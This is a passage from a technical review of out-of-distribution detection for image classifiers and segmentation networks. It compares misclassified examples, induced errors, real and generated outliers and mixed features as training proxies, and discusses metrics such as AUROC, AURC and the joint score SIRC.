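To find these clips, Iqbal and colleagues trained a classifier on only the checked clips and applied it to the unchecked ones. If the prediction was confident but differed from the label, they treated this as a sign that the clip was OOD but similar to a known class. For example, a flute labelled "clarinet" might still get a confident prediction, but a confident prediction of some other class would suggest that the label was wrong. This rule flagged 25.7% of the unchecked clips. If the prediction differed from the label but had low confidence, they treated this as a sign that the clip was unlike any known class. This second rule flagged 13.8%.

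Iqbal and colleagues then replaced the labels of the confidently disputed clips with an equal mixture of the old label and the classifier's prediction. For a network trained from scratch, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.9%. Discarding the unconfidently disputed clips as well made little difference to that network and slightly worsened another. These results show that the disagreements were useful for cleaning the training set, but not how many of the flagged clips were OOD, because a confident disagreement can also come from a mislabelled ID clip or a mistake by the classifier.

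The method depends on a classifier that was not trained on the doubtful labels, because large networks can memorise wrong labels late in training. Once a network has memorised a foreign example's label, that example no longer counts as a training error. If the owner of the animal classifier trained it until it classified every mislabelled fox as a dog, its errors would no longer include the foxes, and it might treat new foxes as familiar.

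In the label-noise study, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the pattern of labelling mistakes can matter as well as their number. They compared labels containing real human mistakes with two artificial versions that had the same share of wrong labels. One kept the real pattern of confusions between classes but placed the mistakes without regard to what each image looked like. The other spread the mistakes evenly over all images and classes.

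Even with only 9% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC for OOD detection fell by over 5%. The three kinds of mistake led to similar classification accuracy, but most detectors did best with the real mistakes and worst with the evenly spread ones. For example, the best AUROC of the energy score on CIFAR-10 was 91.3% with clean labels. With 17% of the labels wrong, it was 89.9% for real mistakes, 81.9% for mistakes that followed only the class pattern, and 77.9% for evenly spread mistakes. (Each figure comes from the best network in its group, so the typical differences may be smaller or larger.)

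Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that a classifier can learn which images to be unsure about when wrong labels are concentrated, while scattered wrong labels lower its confidence everywhere. This agrees with the idea that errors are useful only when they mark particular regions. But their detectors did not learn from errors, and the wrong labels always named one of the known classes, so the study does not show what a detector would learn from errors that include examples from outside those classes.

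### Accuracy and OOD detection in 56 networks

Very accurate classifiers should be worse at OOD detection if it depends on a supply of errors, and better if it depends on good features. Earlier studies mostly reported that detection improved with accuracy, but many compared networks with different architectures or training data. Krumpl and colleagues kept both fixed and varied only the training method. They tested 21 detectors on each of their 56 networks, using eight OOD datasets that ranged from objects similar to those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

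The AUROC tended to rise with accuracy among networks less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, which classifies 76.19% of test images correctly. The rank correlation was 0.38, where 1 means the two always rise together and 0 means no consistent trend. Among networks at least as accurate as the standard one, the correlation was −0.08, a very slight tendency for the AUROC to fall as accuracy rose. Across all the networks, the correlation was 0.04.

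The weighted-average effect in the results of Cen and colleagues cannot fully explain the rise, because Krumpl and colleagues also saw the rise when they tested correct images and errors separately. Both AUROCs rose and then fell as accuracy increased. Their correlation was 0.87, so networks and detectors that separated correct images well from OOD images usually also separated errors well from OOD images, though the AUROC for errors was about 10 points lower.

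The decline at high accuracy is also poor evidence that detectors need errors. Krumpl and colleagues attribute it to training methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images. These methods compress the features and increase the overlap between ID and OOD images. Most of the less accurate networks underwent adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network and has its own effect on the features. In both ranges, accuracy changed along with the training method, so the correlation does not separate their effects.

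The best detector also depended on the network. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%. Detectors such as SCALE, which rescales a network's activations, performed very well on the standard network but much less consistently on the others. GRAM's results varied less.

All the detectors in this study work on already trained networks, none of which was trained for OOD detection. The study therefore provides little evidence about a confidence branch or a learned temperature, which need errors during training. It shows that a low error rate alone does not predict whether a network will separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. All the networks had the same architecture, although a preliminary check on vision transformers, a newer design, gave similar results.

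### Changing the errors and nothing else

The observations so far are mostly correlations. Errors are more common near OOD images, and AbeT failed on digits as errors became scarce, but the features could explain both results. A direct test would change the errors while keeping the features fixed.

One way to do this is to train an AbeT network on CIFAR-10, freeze all of its layers except the temperature layer, and retrain that layer from scratch on three versions of the training labels:

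- the original labels, so that the errors stay where they are
- the original labels, except that each misclassified image takes the class the network predicted for it, so that no errors remain
- the labels of the second version, with wrong labels given to randomly chosen images until there are as many errors as in the first version

All three versions would use the same images and features. If LeVine and colleagues are right, the first version should detect OOD images best, because only its errors mark the images that are difficult for the network. If the third version did as well as the first, the number of errors would matter, but not their location. If all three did equally well, AbeT's success would have to come from its features and cosine logits.

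Freezing the network would leave out a possible effect of errors on the features, which occurs when all the layers train together. The generalized ODIN experiments suggest that this effect could be large, because training with a temperature helped even when the score didn't use the temperature. A second test would therefore need to train complete networks on data that produce equal numbers of errors for different reasons. One training set could contain many badly blurred animals, and another only a few photographs taken from unusual angles. If errors help because they resemble unfamiliar inputs, the network trained on the second set should be better at detecting lorries. The label-noise study comes closest to this design, since it held the share of wrong labels constant and changed their pattern, but it used the same images throughout and so did not compare ambiguous images with rare ones.

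## Comparisons of errors with other proxies

A detector trained on errors may work well because errors are a good proxy for unfamiliar inputs, or because of its architecture, score or training recipe. The AbeT experiments do not separate these explanations. A more informative test would keep the detector the same and change only the proxy. The closest experiment to this comes from semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a photograph.

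### ObsNet, an observer trained on mistakes

*Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021) introduces ObsNet, a detector for networks that segment street scenes. ObsNet is a second network with the same architecture and starting weights as the segmentation network. It takes in the photograph, the segmentation network's output and feature maps from several of that network's intermediate layers. For each pixel, it estimates the probability, o, that the segmentation network has mislabelled that pixel. The segmentation network stays frozen, so it keeps its accuracy.

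The observer's training labels come from comparing the segmentation network's answers with the correct ones. Its loss at each pixel is binary cross-entropy:

−log o if the segmentation network is wrong, and −log(1 − o) if it is right

The best output for pixels that the observer cannot tell apart is therefore their error rate r. Because errors were scarce, Besnier and colleagues weighted each one two or three times as heavily as a correct pixel. With a weight of w, the best output becomes w·r / (w·r + 1 − r). At w = 3, an error rate of 2% gives an output of 5.8%. The output still rises with r, so the weighting does not change the ideal ranking of pixels.

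Most of the observer's useful information evidently came from the segmentation network's internal features. On street scenes from the CamVid dataset with animals pasted into them, an observer trained only on the network's own errors had an AUROC of 89.1%. Without the connections to the network's intermediate layers, the AUROC dropped to 74.4%, but without the photograph it was still 88.2%.

A good segmentation network makes few errors, so an observer trained to predict those errors has few examples to learn from. This may have affected ConfidNet, which also learns from the main network's performance on familiar data, in results reported in the supplement to *Triggering Failures* (2021). On the BDD Anomaly dataset, ConfidNet beat softmax with an older segmentation network, SegNet (AUROC 81.9% against 80.1%), but fell slightly behind with the newer DeepLab v3+ (80.9% against 81.4%). Besnier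 and colleagues attribute this to the newer network making fewer errors.

### Inducing more errors

Their solution was to make the segmentation network fail on purpose. They altered a randomly shaped region of a training image x so that the network would mislabel it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL) · Ω

L is the segmentation network's loss, and its gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease it. Taking the sign makes every change the same size, ε. The mask Ω is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. A small ε can change the network's answer while leaving the picture almost the same to a person. The observer then trains on the altered images as well, and the builder can produce as many errors as needed.

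Unlike an ordinary misclassified image, a perturbed image may lie outside the ID data, so the observer can also learn something about regions of input space where ID inputs never occur.

| Test set | AUROC, own errors | AUROC, induced errors added | FPR@95, own errors | FPR@95, induced errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid with pasted animals | 89.1% | 90.9% | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| StreetHazards | 89.7% | 92.7% | 50.1% | 44.7% |
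| BDD Anomaly | 81.7% | 82.8% | 62.4% | 60.3% |

The induced errors helped on all three datasets, but these figures do not isolate OOD detection, because Besnier and colleagues describe their metrics as covering both misclassified and OOD pixels. Each CamVid test image contains only one pasted animal, and the segmentation network labels about 82% of pixels correctly, so ordinary mistakes probably make up much of what ObsNet had to detect. ObsNet with induced errors was also the best of ten detectors on CamVid images without animals.

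The shape of the perturbed region affected the result. Besnier and colleagues tried two types of perturbation, one that lowers the predicted class's score and one that raises another class's score. With random shapes, FPR@95 on CamVid was 44.6% for both. Perturbing the whole image gave 53.2% and 51.9%, close to the 54.2% without perturbation. Perturbing scattered pixels gave 61.1% and 54.2%, which was worse than no perturbation in one case and no better in the other. If the observer had only needed more errors, all of these perturbations should have helped. Besnier and colleagues think compact regions work because they mimic unknown objects.

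Another possibility is that the observer partly learns to recognise the perturbation. It was very good at finding perturbed squares in test images, which Besnier and colleagues say is expected from its training. Real animals have no such perturbation, so the lower FPR@95 on CamVid must have come from something else the observer learned. But the researchers also appear to have chosen ε = 0.02 using results on the CamVid images with animals, which exist only in the test set. Someone building a detector without OOD data could not choose ε that way.

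### One observer with three proxies

In *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation*, Hariat, Laurent and colleagues (2023) retested ObsNet and added a third kind of training example. Their image generator, Robusta, produces a realistic image from a label map, which marks each pixel as road, sky, car and so on. They inserted the outlines of foreign objects into the label maps of training images and labelled them "car", because the maps had no label for unfamiliar objects. From the altered maps, Robusta generated street scenes containing strange objects in known positions.

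All the detectors in the table use the same DeepLab v3+ segmentation network. The three observers share the ObsNet design and differ in the examples they trained on.

| Training examples | StreetHazards AUROC | StreetHazards FPR@95 | BDD Anomaly AUROC | BDD Anomaly FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax) | 86.60% | 35.74% | 85.15% | 28.78% |
| Own errors | 94.96% | 16.74% | 87.66% | 19.50% |
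| Induced errors | 95.37% | 15.78% | 88.16% | 21.71% |
| Generated outliers | 96.27% | 14.81% | 96.86% | 14.51% |

Here FPR@95 is the share of familiar pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. (The earlier ObsNet figures come from a different segmentation network and count errors as well, so the two tables are not comparable.)

On StreetHazards, a set of computer-generated street scenes with 250 kinds of unfamiliar object, the network's own errors were almost as good a proxy as the generated outliers. The errors account for 8.4 of the 9.7 points by which the best observer's AUROC exceeds that of softmax. On BDD Anomaly, a set of real photographs with motorcycles and trains as the unfamiliar objects, they account for only 2.5 of 11.7 points. Induced errors hardly changed the AUROC on either dataset, and on BDD Anomaly they made FPR@95 slightly worse. The comparison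 gives no spread over repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

A more serious weakness of errors appears in the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are unfamiliar, and the AUPR averages it over thresholds that catch more and more of the unfamiliar pixels. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends heavily on the pixels that the detector ranks as most suspicious. On BDD Anomaly, it was 4.50% for softmax but 1.01% for the observer trained on the network's own errors. Training with induced errors raised the observer's AUPR to 1.71%, and training with generated outliers raised it to 5.53%. Although the observer trained on the network's own errors separated familiar from unfamiliar pixels better than softmax overall, the pixels it ranked as most suspicious were more often false alarms.

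This is probably because segmentation networks make many of their mistakes along the edges of objects and on small, distant ones. An observer trained on these mistakes should score such pixels highest, above a whole train that the network confidently mislabels. On StreetHazards, however, the observer trained on errors had a higher AUPR than softmax (10.58% against 6.91%), so the problem does not arise on every dataset.

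The generated outliers contain information that errors lack, because someone chose the foreign outlines and decided to place them in the street as whole objects. Robusta then rendered them as cars, which may have made them resemble the motorcycles and trains in BDD Anomaly. This resemblance could partly explain the large gain on that dataset.

Induced errors sometimes outperformed generated outliers. On RoadAnomaly, a set of photographs of unusual dangers such as giraffes and boats, ObsNet with induced errors had an FPR@95 of 26.7% (lower is better), compared with 45.3% for a detector trained directly to separate Robusta's foreign objects from everything else. The second detector was better at finding whole objects, but it was not an ObsNet observer, so the comparison reflects a difference in design as well as in proxy.

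### Training on real outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, uses no errors and no separate detector. Its loss is

average of −log p_y(x) over ID inputs + λ · average of KL(U ‖ p(x̃)) over outliers

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the classifier's probabilities for an outlier x̃ are from the uniform distribution U:

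KL(U ‖ p) = Σ_k (1/K) · log[(1/K) / p_k]

The penalty is 1.30 for the lorry to which the animal classifier gave probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. It falls to zero when each animal has a probability of one third. Training on lorries in this way penalises confident answers about them, in the hope that the classifier will also have low confidence on bicycles and X-rays.

How well outlier exposure generalizes depends on the outliers used in training and on what the classifier later encounters. In *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 86.9% when the OOD images were house numbers, but 75.7% when they came from CIFAR-10, whose photographs are far more like those in CIFAR-100. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) varied the outliers instead,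 training two kinds of network on CIFAR-100 with different outlier sets and testing them on TinyImageNet, which was not used as an outlier set. Outliers close to CIFAR-100 helped most, and house numbers helped least.

A test can also overstate the benefit of outlier exposure if the training outliers and the OOD test images share classes, because the classifier has already been trained to reject those classes. Zhang and colleagues point out that the previous version of their benchmark had this flaw. OpenOOD v1.5 keeps the classes separate, but for CIFAR it still takes the training outliers and some test images from related collections of web photographs, so the outliers may be more like the test images than someone building a detector could count on.

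### OpenMix: outliers as stand-ins for errors

If errors and unfamiliar inputs were interchangeable for a detector, outliers should also be a good proxy for errors. *OpenMix* tested this by training classifiers on CIFAR with and without outlier exposure, using 300,000 random images as outliers. The detection score was each classifier's highest softmax probability. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for two of the three architectures. The OOD figures are averages over six datasets of textures, house numbers and scenes.

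| Network and training | AUROC, finding errors | FPR@95, finding errors | AUROC, finding OOD | FPR@95, finding OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, ordinary | 90.1% | 43.3% | 89.9% | 51.7% |
| ResNet110, outlier exposure | 90.0% | 46.9% | 98.0% | 5.3% |
| ResNet110, OpenMix | 92.1% | 39.6% | 93.2% | 39.7% |
| WideResNet, ordinary | 93.1% | 30.2% | 92.3% | 40.8% |
| WideResNet, outlier exposure | 93.1% | 38.8% | 98.6% | 3.5% |
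| WideResNet, OpenMix | 94.8% | 22.1% | 96.9% | 16.9% |

Outlier exposure nearly solved OOD detection on these datasets but did not improve error detection. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the ResNet110's AUROC for detecting errors from 84.9% to 83.8%.

To explain this, the researchers divided the average distance between the features of same-class images by the average distance between the centres of different classes. Outlier exposure lowered this ratio, meaning that classes became more compact relative to the gaps between them. Compact classes leave more room around them for OOD images, but they also place errors in the same small regions as correct answers. Confidence on correctly classified images also fell, which made them harder to tell from errors.

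OpenMix changes outlier exposure in two ways. It adds a "reject" class for outliers, so the classifier no longer has to spread their probability over the known classes. It also blends each outlier with a training image, pixel by pixel. For example, a blend of 70% cat and 30% lorry, where the lorry is the outlier, gets the label "70% cat, 30% reject". This trains the classifier to give intermediate confidence to images that fall between the known classes and the outliers, which ordinary training data rarely includes.

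The reject class and blending worked best together. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the reject class alone raised the AUROC for errors from 90.1% to 91.2%. Blending alone, with uniform probabilities in place of the reject class, lowered it to 87.1%. Using both raised it to 92.1%. The classifier's accuracy also rose, from 94.3% to 95.0%, so some of the benefit may come from generally better training. Even blending with Gaussian noise improved error detection, although real images worked better.

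OpenMix is still much worse than outlier exposure at detecting OOD images. With the ResNet110, it accepted 39.7% of them, compared with 5.3% for outlier exposure. Blending moves the outliers towards the errors, which appears to make them much less useful for recognising whole unfamiliar images.

*OpenMix* also compares its method with ConfidNet, using a VGG-16 because more accurate networks make too few training errors for ConfidNet to learn from. The AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 was 91.2% for softmax, 92.1% for ConfidNet and 93.6% for OpenMix. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet and OpenMix were almost level, at 87.2% and 87.5%. The ConfidNet results come from an earlier paper, so the training may have differed. Still, the comparison shows no clear advantage from training on misclassified examples, even when the task is to detect misclassification.

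### Outliers made near the boundary

Random outliers are often too easy to recognise, so some researchers generate harder ones. Kimin Lee and colleagues used a generator to produce examples at the edge of the training data. They wanted examples near the boundary between familiar data and everything else, whereas many errors lie near the boundary between two familiar classes.

A recent method of this kind is SynOOD, from *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a photograph of a familiar object, such as a panda. A language model that can process images lists the other things in the picture, such as bamboo, a tourist and a railing, and an image generator repaints the picture using these words as its prompt. After each attempt, the method uses the gradient of an ordinary classifier's energy score to adjust the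 noise the generator works from. Three rounds produce a picture with the style and setting of the original but without the panda.

The method uses these pictures to fine-tune CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP compares each image with the names of the known classes and with negative labels, a long list of other words. Fine-tuning makes the repainted pictures match the negative labels more strongly. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the researchers report an AUROC 2.80% higher and an FPR@95 11.13% lower than those of existing methods.

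SynOOD relies heavily on outside knowledge, although it needs no collection of OOD images. Its language model, image generator and CLIP all learned from huge datasets that probably include many of the "unfamiliar" objects in the tests. Misclassified training examples require only the classifier and its labelled data, so someone building a detector for medical scans or weld measurements could use them where general models may be of little help.

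### BootOOD: stand-ins mixed from familiar classes

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, use neither errors nor outside data. They pick two training images from different classes, with features h₁ and h₂, and mix them:

h_mix = λ·h₁ + (1 − λ)·h₂

The method relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues after the network already classifies its whole training set correctly. Each class's features then gather tightly around their average. Measured from the centre of all the features, these class averages have about the same length m and point in directions that are equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), so the length of a mixture satisfies

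‖h_mix‖² = m² · [1 − 2λ(1 − λ) · C/(C − 1)]

An equal mixture of two classes has a length of 0.67m with ten classes and about 0.70m with a hundred, so mixtures are always shorter than the averages of real classes. BootOOD increases this difference during training by assigning each mixture one of several target lengths, all below that of familiar features. It also pushes mixtures away from the directions of the known classes. After training, the detector drops the extra layers and computes an ordinary score from the classifier.

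BootOOD begins this second stage only after the network has stopped making training errors, which is when the 2018 confidence branch stopped working. BootOOD's stand-ins have a practical advantage over training errors because they do not run out as the classifier improves.

Wang and colleagues followed the OpenOOD protocol with a ResNet-18, as Zhang and colleagues had done when they retested softmax and the confidence branch, which learns from errors. The two sets of results can therefore be compared. The table gives AUROCs on near-OOD images.

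| Training data | Softmax, ordinary training | Confidence branch | BootOOD, softmax score | BootOOD, best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 89.8% | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 71.6% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 79.1% | 84.2% | 84.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the confidence branch does slightly better than BootOOD with the softmax score, and its FPR@95 of 31.3% matches that of BootOOD's best score. Unlike the confidence branch, BootOOD outperforms ordinary softmax on all three datasets, but its gain is only about one or two points when it also uses the softmax score.

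The last column is harder to interpret because the best score differs between datasets. It is feature length on CIFAR-10, the entropy of the class probabilities on CIFAR-100 and softmax on ImageNet-200. The choice can matter a lot, since feature length had an AUROC of 43.1% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than chance. Wang and colleagues say they selected the score using only ID validation images, but measuring how well a score rejects OOD images requires OOD images, so someone without them might have chosen a different score.

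The CIFAR-100 result also raises doubts about how BootOOD works. Wang and colleagues say that OOD images on that dataset have shorter features than ID images, with only a narrow overlap. If so, feature length should have been an excellent score. In their experiments, removing the training on target lengths lowered the AUROC by 4.2%, more than removing any other part of the method, which suggests that the mixtures do matter. But this training also changes the features, so it may improve detection for reasons other than feature length.

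With ID images as the positive class, outlier exposure, which trains on real outliers, had a higher AUPR than BootOOD on CIFAR-10 (94.6% against 93.8%) and ImageNet-200 (70.5% against 68.2%), but a lower one on CIFAR-100 (83.8% against 84.9%).

### What each proxy teaches, and which comparisons are fair

The stand-ins shape what a detector's score responds to, and they require different things of the builder.

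| Proxy | What it teaches the score to respond to | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own errors | Inputs like those it tends to get wrong | Labelled ID data and enough errors |
| Induced errors | Inputs on which small changes have made it fail | Access to the network's gradients |
| Real outliers | Differences between ID data and the chosen collection | A suitable collection |
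| Outliers blended with ID images | Inputs partway between familiar and foreign | A collection, though noise also helps |
| Images made near the ID–OOD boundary | Familiar-looking scenes without a known object | A generator, often with outside knowledge |
| Mixed features of two classes | Features between known classes | ID data and a network trained to neural collapse |

An equal mixture of cat and dog features resembles the blurred cat more than the lorry. BootOOD therefore assumes, as detectors trained on errors do, that unfamiliar inputs will land between the known classes. Wang and colleagues argue that OOD images similar to the known classes tend to lie there. The assumption is less natural for house numbers or noise.

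The evidence for ranking these proxies is uneven, because most studies changed other things along with the proxy.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else changed or remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| ObsNet with and without induced errors | Segmentation network, observer, dataset | The measure counts errors as well as OOD pixels, and OOD images may have guided the choice of ε |
| ObsNet with own errors, induced errors and generated outliers | Segmentation network, observer design, test images | The number of training images, and possibly the tuning |
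| Outlier exposure and OpenMix | Architecture, ID data, outlier collection, score | The training target changes along with the outliers |
| Confidence branch and BootOOD | Architecture, ID data, test images | Length of training and choice of score |
| SynOOD and earlier detectors | ID data and test images | Pretrained models, negative labels and fine-tuning |

Only the ObsNet comparison by Hariat and colleagues tests errors and outliers in the same detector on OOD inputs alone. Generated outliers beat the network's own errors on both datasets, by 1.3 points of AUROC on one and 9.2 on the other. None of the comparisons here trains the same image classifier's detector on errors, real outliers and mixed features in turn, with equal tuning and no OOD images to guide it.

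## Tests that count errors and unfamiliar inputs together

Most of the comparisons so far rank detectors by how well they separate OOD inputs from all ID inputs. In such a test, rejecting a misclassified ID input is a false alarm, but in a test of failure detection it is a success. Detectors trained on misclassified examples tend to reject misclassified inputs, so whether they score well can depend on which test is used.

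### Two detectors and two tests

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 animal photographs and 1,000 photographs of other things. The classifier labels 900 of the animals correctly and 100 wrongly. Detector A is good at recognising errors, and detector B is slightly better than A at recognising unfamiliar objects.

| Photographs rejected | Of 900 correct | Of 100 wrong | Of 1,000 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
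| Detector A | 20 | 80 | 700 |
| Detector B | 20 | 10 | 750 |

An OOD test adds the first two columns together. Detector A rejects 10% of the ID photographs and catches 70% of the OOD ones. Detector B rejects 3% and catches 75%, so it does better on both measures.

A user who wants only correct answers would instead count errors and OOD photographs together, and would prefer detector A. Both detectors accept 880 correct answers, but A also accepts 320 photographs that it should have rejected (20 errors and 300 OOD photographs), while B accepts 340 (90 errors and 250 OOD photographs).

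The result depends on how common OOD inputs are. With N of them, A wrongly accepts 20 + 0.3N photographs and B wrongly accepts 90 + 0.25N, so B is better once N exceeds 1,400. The result also depends on which mistake is worse. Xia and Bouganis (2022) assign a penalty of β to an accepted error and 1 − β to an accepted OOD input in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. In the example, A has the lower total penalty if β is above about 0.42. They point out that users can choose β freely but usually know little about the share of OOD inputs to expect.

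Studies of failure detection often report the AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that are errors or OOD inputs. Risk is 320/1,200 = 26.7% for detector A and 340/1,220 = 27.9% for B. The AURC averages risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better. Unlike the AUROC, it improves directly when the classifier becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors to accept.

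### How errors affect published OOD results

LeVine and colleagues ran a split test on CIFAR-10, in which all four detectors were worse at separating OOD images from misclassified images than from correctly classified ones. AbeT's FPR@95 was 38.8% for misclassified images and 11.0% for correctly classified ones. They list as a limitation that most of AbeT's failures involve misclassified images. But when a misclassified image scores like an OOD image, that isn't a problem for a user who wants to reject both.

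The figures fit less well with their explanation of AbeT, which is that it treats OOD images like errors. If so, AbeT might have particular trouble telling OOD images from errors, yet it had the least trouble of the four. The test also doesn't compare correctly classified images with errors, so it can't show whether AbeT avoids the usual weakness of OOD detectors at finding errors. AbeT should avoid that weakness if it learned mainly from misclassified training examples.

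Errors lowered softmax's AUROC for OOD detection by nine points in the CIFAR-100 tests by Cen and colleagues. Results from Zhu and Zhang imply a larger effect on corrupted images. They tested classifiers on mixtures of corrupted familiar images and OOD images. Because the mixtures had about as many errors as OOD images, the AUROC for catching both is roughly midway between the AUROC for catching errors and the AUROC for separating OOD images from correctly classified ones. On lightly corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was 84.7% for errors and 83.0% for both, which implies about 81% for the latter. The ordinary OOD test gave 69.4%, about 12 points lower, because the classifier got a third of the corrupted images wrong.

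### When better OOD detection makes failure detection worse

A new score can do better in an OOD test either by moving OOD inputs further from correctly classified ones or by moving errors closer to the correct ones. The second makes failure detection worse. Xia and Bouganis found this second pattern when they compared the energy score with softmax, using a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as OOD data. Energy did better in the OOD test only because it gave errors scores closer to those of correctly classified images. It separated OOD images from correct ones no better than softmax did, and it was worse at separating errors from correct ones.

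Their explanation is that cross-entropy trains the softmax probabilities to match the true probability of each class, which determines how likely a prediction is to be right. Detectors that use the logits or features in other ways gain information about whether an input is unfamiliar but lose some information about whether the prediction is wrong.

Zhu and Zhang applied the two scores to the same fine-tuned network, so differences between networks don't affect the comparison. The figures are AUROCs on lightly corrupted images, and "both" refers to separating correctly classified images from errors and OOD images together.

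| Data and score | Errors | OOD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 90.5% | 87.9% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 84.2% | 89.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 84.5% | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 79.7% | 75.6% | 81.5% |

Energy looks better in the OOD column on both datasets and worse in the other two.

The same reversal appears in video. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, energy detected OOD inputs better than softmax for a classifier of human actions in the HMDB51 dataset, with an average AUROC of 92.6% against 90.1% across four OOD datasets. Softmax was better at detecting errors on HMDB51, with an AUROC of 88.3% against 85.0%. Softmax also had a lower AURC for errors on three of the four action datasets tested, and the two methods were almost tied on the fourth.

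These results agree with earlier work. Zhu and Zhang cite studies by Zhu and colleagues in which popular OOD methods made error detection worse on clean images. Li and colleagues credit Jaeger and colleagues, among others, with showing that better OOD detection does not necessarily improve failure detection.

### SIRC: adding feature information to softmax

Xia and Bouganis designed a score that would catch more OOD inputs while still ranking errors about as well as softmax. They call it SIRC, for softmax information retaining combination. It combines a softmax score S₁, such as the highest probability, with a second score S₂ computed from the features:

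C = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁max is the highest value S₁ can take, which is 1 for a probability. S₂ should be lower on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, but it need not distinguish errors from correct answers. For example, S₂ can be the sum of the absolute values of the features, or a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which ID features mainly vary.

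The first factor measures the uncertainty in the softmax output, and the second increases that value when the features look unusual. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of ID inputs, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. Both settings come from ID data, so the method needs no OOD images or labels for errors.

The animal classifier gives the photograph of the lorry the same softmax confidence as the sharp photograph of the cat, but suppose the lorry's S₂ is five standard deviations below the ID average.

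| Photograph | Softmax confidence | S₂ | Multiplier | SIRC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat | 0.936 | average | 1.05 | −0.07 |
| Blurred cat | 0.5 | average | 1.05 | −0.52 |
| Lorry | 0.936 | 5 below average | 8.39 | −0.54 |

The multiplier is close to 1 for ordinary features, so the two cats keep their softmax order. The lorry's score falls to about that of the blurred cat, so a single threshold can reject both. With a weighted sum of the scores, which some earlier detectors used, ordinary variation in S₂ could also reorder familiar photographs. SIRC still has trouble with extreme confidence. If the lorry's confidence were 0.9999, its score would be −0.0008, and the detector would rank it above the sharp cat.

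In 2022, Xia and Bouganis found that SIRC consistently matched or beat softmax in experiments with convolutional networks on ImageNet-sized images. In later tests, SIRC's gains were small and it sometimes did worse than softmax. Li and colleagues tested SIRC with the highest probability and the summed features. On CIFAR-100, its AURC (lower is better) was 19.9% against 20.3% for softmax with near-OOD images, and 35.5% against 36.8% with far-OOD images. For DeiT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, SIRC was slightly worse, at 24.5% against 24.1% with near-OOD images and 10.2% against 9.8% with far-OOD images. On the corrupted CIFAR-100 mixtures, Zhu and Zhang report an AUROC of 83.8% for SIRC and 83.0% for softmax.

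### Joint metrics with two thresholds

Li and colleagues set separate thresholds for an OOD score and a confidence score, and their detector accepts an input only if it reaches both. They propose two metrics for such a detector, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS stands for double scoring.

The F1 score is a balance between precision, the share of accepted inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and recall, the share of all ID inputs that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly. It simplifies to

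F1 = 2 · (correct answers accepted) / (all inputs accepted + all ID inputs)

In the example, detector A scores 2 × 880 / (1,200 + 1,000) = 80.0% and detector B scores 79.3%. Recall includes the classifier's errors in its denominator, so even a detector that rejected exactly the right inputs would score only 94.7% here. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC averages the lowest risk that any pair achieves at each level of coverage, where coverage counts only ID inputs.

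Two scores can't do worse than one of them alone, because the other has no effect if its threshold is low enough. Li and colleagues report that double scoring consistently outperforms single scoring, but some improvement was guaranteed. The size of the improvement is more informative, though still optimistic, because the metrics use the thresholds that work best on the test data.

The table gives the AURC for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with each OOD score used alone and then paired with softmax confidence. ReAct clips unusually large activations, and ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are.

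| OOD score | Near OOD, alone | Near OOD, with softmax | Far OOD, alone | Far OOD, with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 20.3% | – | 36.8% | – |
| Energy | 20.6% | 19.8% | 34.6% | 34.2% |
| ReAct | 21.4% | 20.0% | 33.6% | 33.1% |
| KNN | 22.1% | 19.7% | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| ViM | 27.1% | 19.8% | 35.9% | 32.1% |
| GRAM | 53.6% | 20.1% | 54.9% | 31.3% |

GRAM was by far the worst score when used alone, but the best one to combine with softmax on far-OOD images. This fits the finding that GRAM can separate OOD images from familiar ones but tells errors from correct answers no better than chance. Softmax supplies the information that GRAM lacks. Researchers who compared only single scores would have discarded GRAM.

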